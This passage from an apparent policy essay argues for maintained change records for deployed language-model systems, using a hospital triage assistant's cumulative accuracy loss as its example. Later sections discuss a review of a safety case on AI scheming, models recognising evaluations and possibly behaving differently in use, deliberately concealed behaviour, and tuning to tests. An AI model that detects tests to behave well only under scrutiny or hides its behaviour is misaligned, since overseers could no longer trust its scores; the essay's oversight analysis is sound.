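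Under the template from Lee and colleagues, all four changes would pass if the hospital chose the previous version for comparison, because none is significantly worse. They would also pass a stricter rule that required the whole interval to stay within 2 points of the previous version, because the lowest end of any of those intervals is −1.9.

Compared with the January version, however, the assistant after change 4 misses 47 cases that it originally recognised and recognises 15 that it originally missed. This is a fall of 3.2 points, with a margin of about 1.5, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the test cases resemble real patients and 20 urgent patients use the assistant each day, it now underrates four or five more of them each week than it did in January. The fall was already statistically significant after change 2, and the 2-point limit would have blocked that change if the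 hospital had measured it against the January version.

The people who approved the changes could easily have overlooked the total loss. The head of nursing approved a shorter prompt, and the IT manager approved cheaper hosting and quicker replies, and each saw a loss of less than one point. If every entry includes the comparison with the baseline, whoever approves the next change sees the total.

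The record does not identify the cause, but it shortens the search. The hospital still has every component, so it can restore the old ones one at a time and rerun the test. Suppose restoring the 2,000-token reasoning limit brings back 19 of the 32 lost cases, although lowering it lost only 7 in August. This would suggest that the shorter limit does more harm with the new weights. This is plausible because reasoning hid much of the effect of harmful fine-tuning in Kaplan's experiments. For the same reason, the entry for change 4 ought to include results with reasoning switched off. It ought also to include a test of what the assistant refuses, because fine-tuning on correct medical advice can weaken refusals. Kaplan also recommends keeping every reply, so that old versions can be rescored later with a better method.

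The expiry dates cover changes that nobody enters in the record. Patients in January have different illnesses from patients in July, and the host may alter its software without telling the hospital. The six-month limit is a judgement, so the entry should give the reasons for it. The entry should also list the events that make the evidence expire sooner, such as two missed heart attacks in a month or any change to a listed component.

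The test needs its own record. If new national guidelines reclassify some cases as urgent, the hospital must change its answer key, and scores from before and after the change can't be compared until it rescores the stored replies. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that every evaluation have a version number, a named maintainer and a list of events that should make people reconsider it, such as models starting to get nearly everything right or having seen the questions in training.

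### Who should keep the record

In the example, the host made change 1 and the hospital made the other three. The hospital could not have written an accurate entry for change 1 unless the host had told it about the new precision. The simplest workable rule is probably that whoever changes a component writes its entry, and the deployer combines the entries for its own product. A shared format such as SPDX would help because one company's software could read another's entries. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is a set of questions for companies preparing for the EU's AI Act, including how they record who initiated and who approved each modification. In the example, the initiator and the approver are often different people, and for change 1 they work for different organisations.

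The deployer should run the tests on its own product, since a provider cannot know which behaviours a hospital depends on. But it should not be the only one to choose the limits. Abbas and colleagues point out that operators have an interest in loose limits, because these make more deployments look acceptable. They suggest that regulators, independent third parties or the people who bear the risk help to set the limits, depending on the field, and that operators at least publish them with reasons. The hospital's limit of 2 points means accepting up to 20 more missed cases per 1,000, and its patients and its IT department might disagree about whether that is acceptable.

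For a service like ChatGPT, one company is provider, host and deployer, so it has all the information and nobody else can check its entries. Outside assessors could check them, but they need good access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers worked mostly from published documents. They could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also asked DeepMind to justify how long the argument would remain valid and to describe the behaviour that would invalidate it, because DeepMind was trying to improve some of the abilities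 that the argument assumed were weak.

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. At that pace, reviewers could barely keep up with the hospital's four changes a year, and a large provider makes far more. Outsiders working this way can check a major release but can't maintain a record.

Assessors who work inside a company are better placed. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask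 for delays.

With this access, an assessor could choose 20 changes at random from a company's deployment logs and check whether each has an entry, whether the tests took place and whether the configuration in use matches the approved one. It would be a mistake to have assessors write the entries, because they would then be auditing their own work and would have to rely on engineers to tell them about each change. Lee and colleagues suggest a registry that stores checked safety cases so that regulators and auditors can trace changes and compare systems. A similar registry could hold the entries of companies that have closed or have withdrawn a product.

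### Snapshots, unlisted behaviours and user memory

Developers who pin a snapshot still need a record, although some will say they don't. Pinning is good practice, and for a simple product with one pinned model and one prompt, the record might be a single page. But changes 2 and 3 in the example together caused a 1.6-point drop without changing the weights, so pinning the weights would not have prevented it. Content-hashed versions have the same limitation if the hash covers only the model. Providers also retire snapshots, which forces customers to move to another model. A customer that has kept the old model's answers can at least measure what changed.

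A more basic objection is that no specification of a language model can be complete, because nobody can list everything the model does. This is true, so an as-maintained record can't guarantee behaviour the way a drawing guarantees the diameter of a bolt. The record can still include a nearly complete list of parts, because people chose them, and measurements of the behaviours that matter most for one use. The hospital, for example, doesn't need to know how its assistant writes poetry. The main weakness is that the record can miss a behaviour that matters but that nobody thought to test, as happened with sycophancy in GPT-4o. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have no principled measure of coverage. After such a failure, the list of parts is still useful because it shows what changed and what can be restored.

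A provider can describe its memory system without describing each person's memories, which addresses the objection that a service with a billion users, each with their own stored facts, has too many configurations to manage. Abbas and colleagues recommend treating memory as a governed data store, with rules for what the system may write, when it may retrieve an item, how long it keeps it and how users can delete it. These rules are the same for many users and can have a version number. The provider can then test each new version with a handful of invented users, such as one with no memories, one with ordinary ones and one whose stored facts describe a mental health crisis.

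Rules and invented users won't explain a particular complaint. An investigator needs the memories the model received with the question, so the service would have to log them or let the user export them. A model whose weights change as it learns from each user is harder to document. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, and that a model which keeps learning has no frozen version for the evaluation to describe. Each user's copy would need its own record, and probably automatic tests after every learning period.

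### Speed and secrecy

If a model starts giving out dangerous instructions on a Sunday night, its provider should not wait for a committee before fixing it. Keeping a record doesn't have to cause such a delay. The engineer can make the fix at once and write four lines recording what changed, when, who decided, and when the tests are due. The test deadline works like the deadline for repairing a deferred defect on an aircraft. If the provider has not run the tests by then, it has to run them or undo the fix. OpenAI's emergency change to the GPT-4o system prompt would have fitted this procedure easily.

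Quick changes are also among those that most need a record, because people check them least. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes two failures outside AI. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. An entry in the record can require a staged release and a tested rollback, which might have limited the damage in these cases, though the entry itself would not have stopped either fault.

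If every routine edit to a prompt needs 1,000 test cases and a signature, a company will make fewer edits, including good ones. The burden depends mainly on how much of the testing the company can automate. A reasonable compromise is to run a small set of tests after every change and the full set after larger ones, as long as the company always compares both sets of results with the baseline.

The concern about attackers is strongest for safety filters. An entry stating that a filter no longer checks text in a certain language would help anyone trying to get past it. Competitors could also learn from a detailed record how a provider cuts its costs. The provider can address both concerns by keeping two versions: a full record for itself and its assessors, and a public one that gives the date, the type of component and the measured effect on users. For a security fix, the public entry can wait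 until the fix is complete.

A company could rewrite a private record after an accident. To guard against this, it can publish a hash of each entry on the day it writes it. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, but if the company later shows an investigator an altered entry, that entry's hash won't match the published one. A matching hash proves only that the entry is unchanged, so an assessor still has to check that it was true.

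Some details are evidently less sensitive than companies might claim. Together AI publishes the precision of the models it hosts, and xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. If a competitor refuses to disclose the same details, customers can reasonably ask what it would lose by publishing them.

### Tuning to the tests, and recognising them

If a provider's duties depend on its scores on a fixed set of prompts, it has a reason to train its models to do well on those prompts. Abraham and Bucknall accept that their triggers have this weakness. They suggest replacing the tests regularly and giving qualified outsiders access to prompts the provider hasn't seen, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

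Hidden prompts don't stay hidden for long, because an assessor who tests a hosted model has to send it the prompts, which leaves them in the provider's logs. Each prompt can safely be used only a few times unless the provider agrees not to keep or study them. But even a small hidden set is useful alongside a public one. If a model's score on the public set rises by five points after an update and its score on comparable hidden questions doesn't change, the provider has probably tuned the model to the test, whether or not it meant to.

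A deeper problem is that a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave well in the test and differently in use. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs than before that the model detected it was being evaluated. Kaplan cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to detect the evaluation.

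A score can be accurate even when the model shows signs of recognising the test. In Kaplan's experiments, Qwen mentioned being tested in its reasoning on 11% to 15% of questions, both before and after fine-tuning on medical advice. When the prompt contained 100 harmful medical answers, the figure rose to 75%, yet the model's answers to the test questions showed no measurable drift. Kaplan also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and neither result applies to a model that deliberately hides its behaviour.

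Test recognition is a particular problem for a record of changes. If a model recognises tests equally often before and after an update, the effect on the two scores may largely cancel out. But if the update makes the model better at recognising tests, its scores can improve on the baseline while its behaviour with real users stays the same or gets worse. An entry should therefore include a measure of recognition next to the scores, such as how often the model's reasoning mentions a test.

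Kaplan considers two defences: questions drawn unpredictably from real use, and readings of the model's internal state. For the first, the hospital could take 200 real descriptions from last month, with the patients' permission and without their names, and run them through the old and new versions. These would be harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary work because they come from actual use. They are less suitable for rare dangers, since a month of real messages may contain none. Internal readings could help there, but Kaplan did not test them on a model that was deliberately concealing a change.
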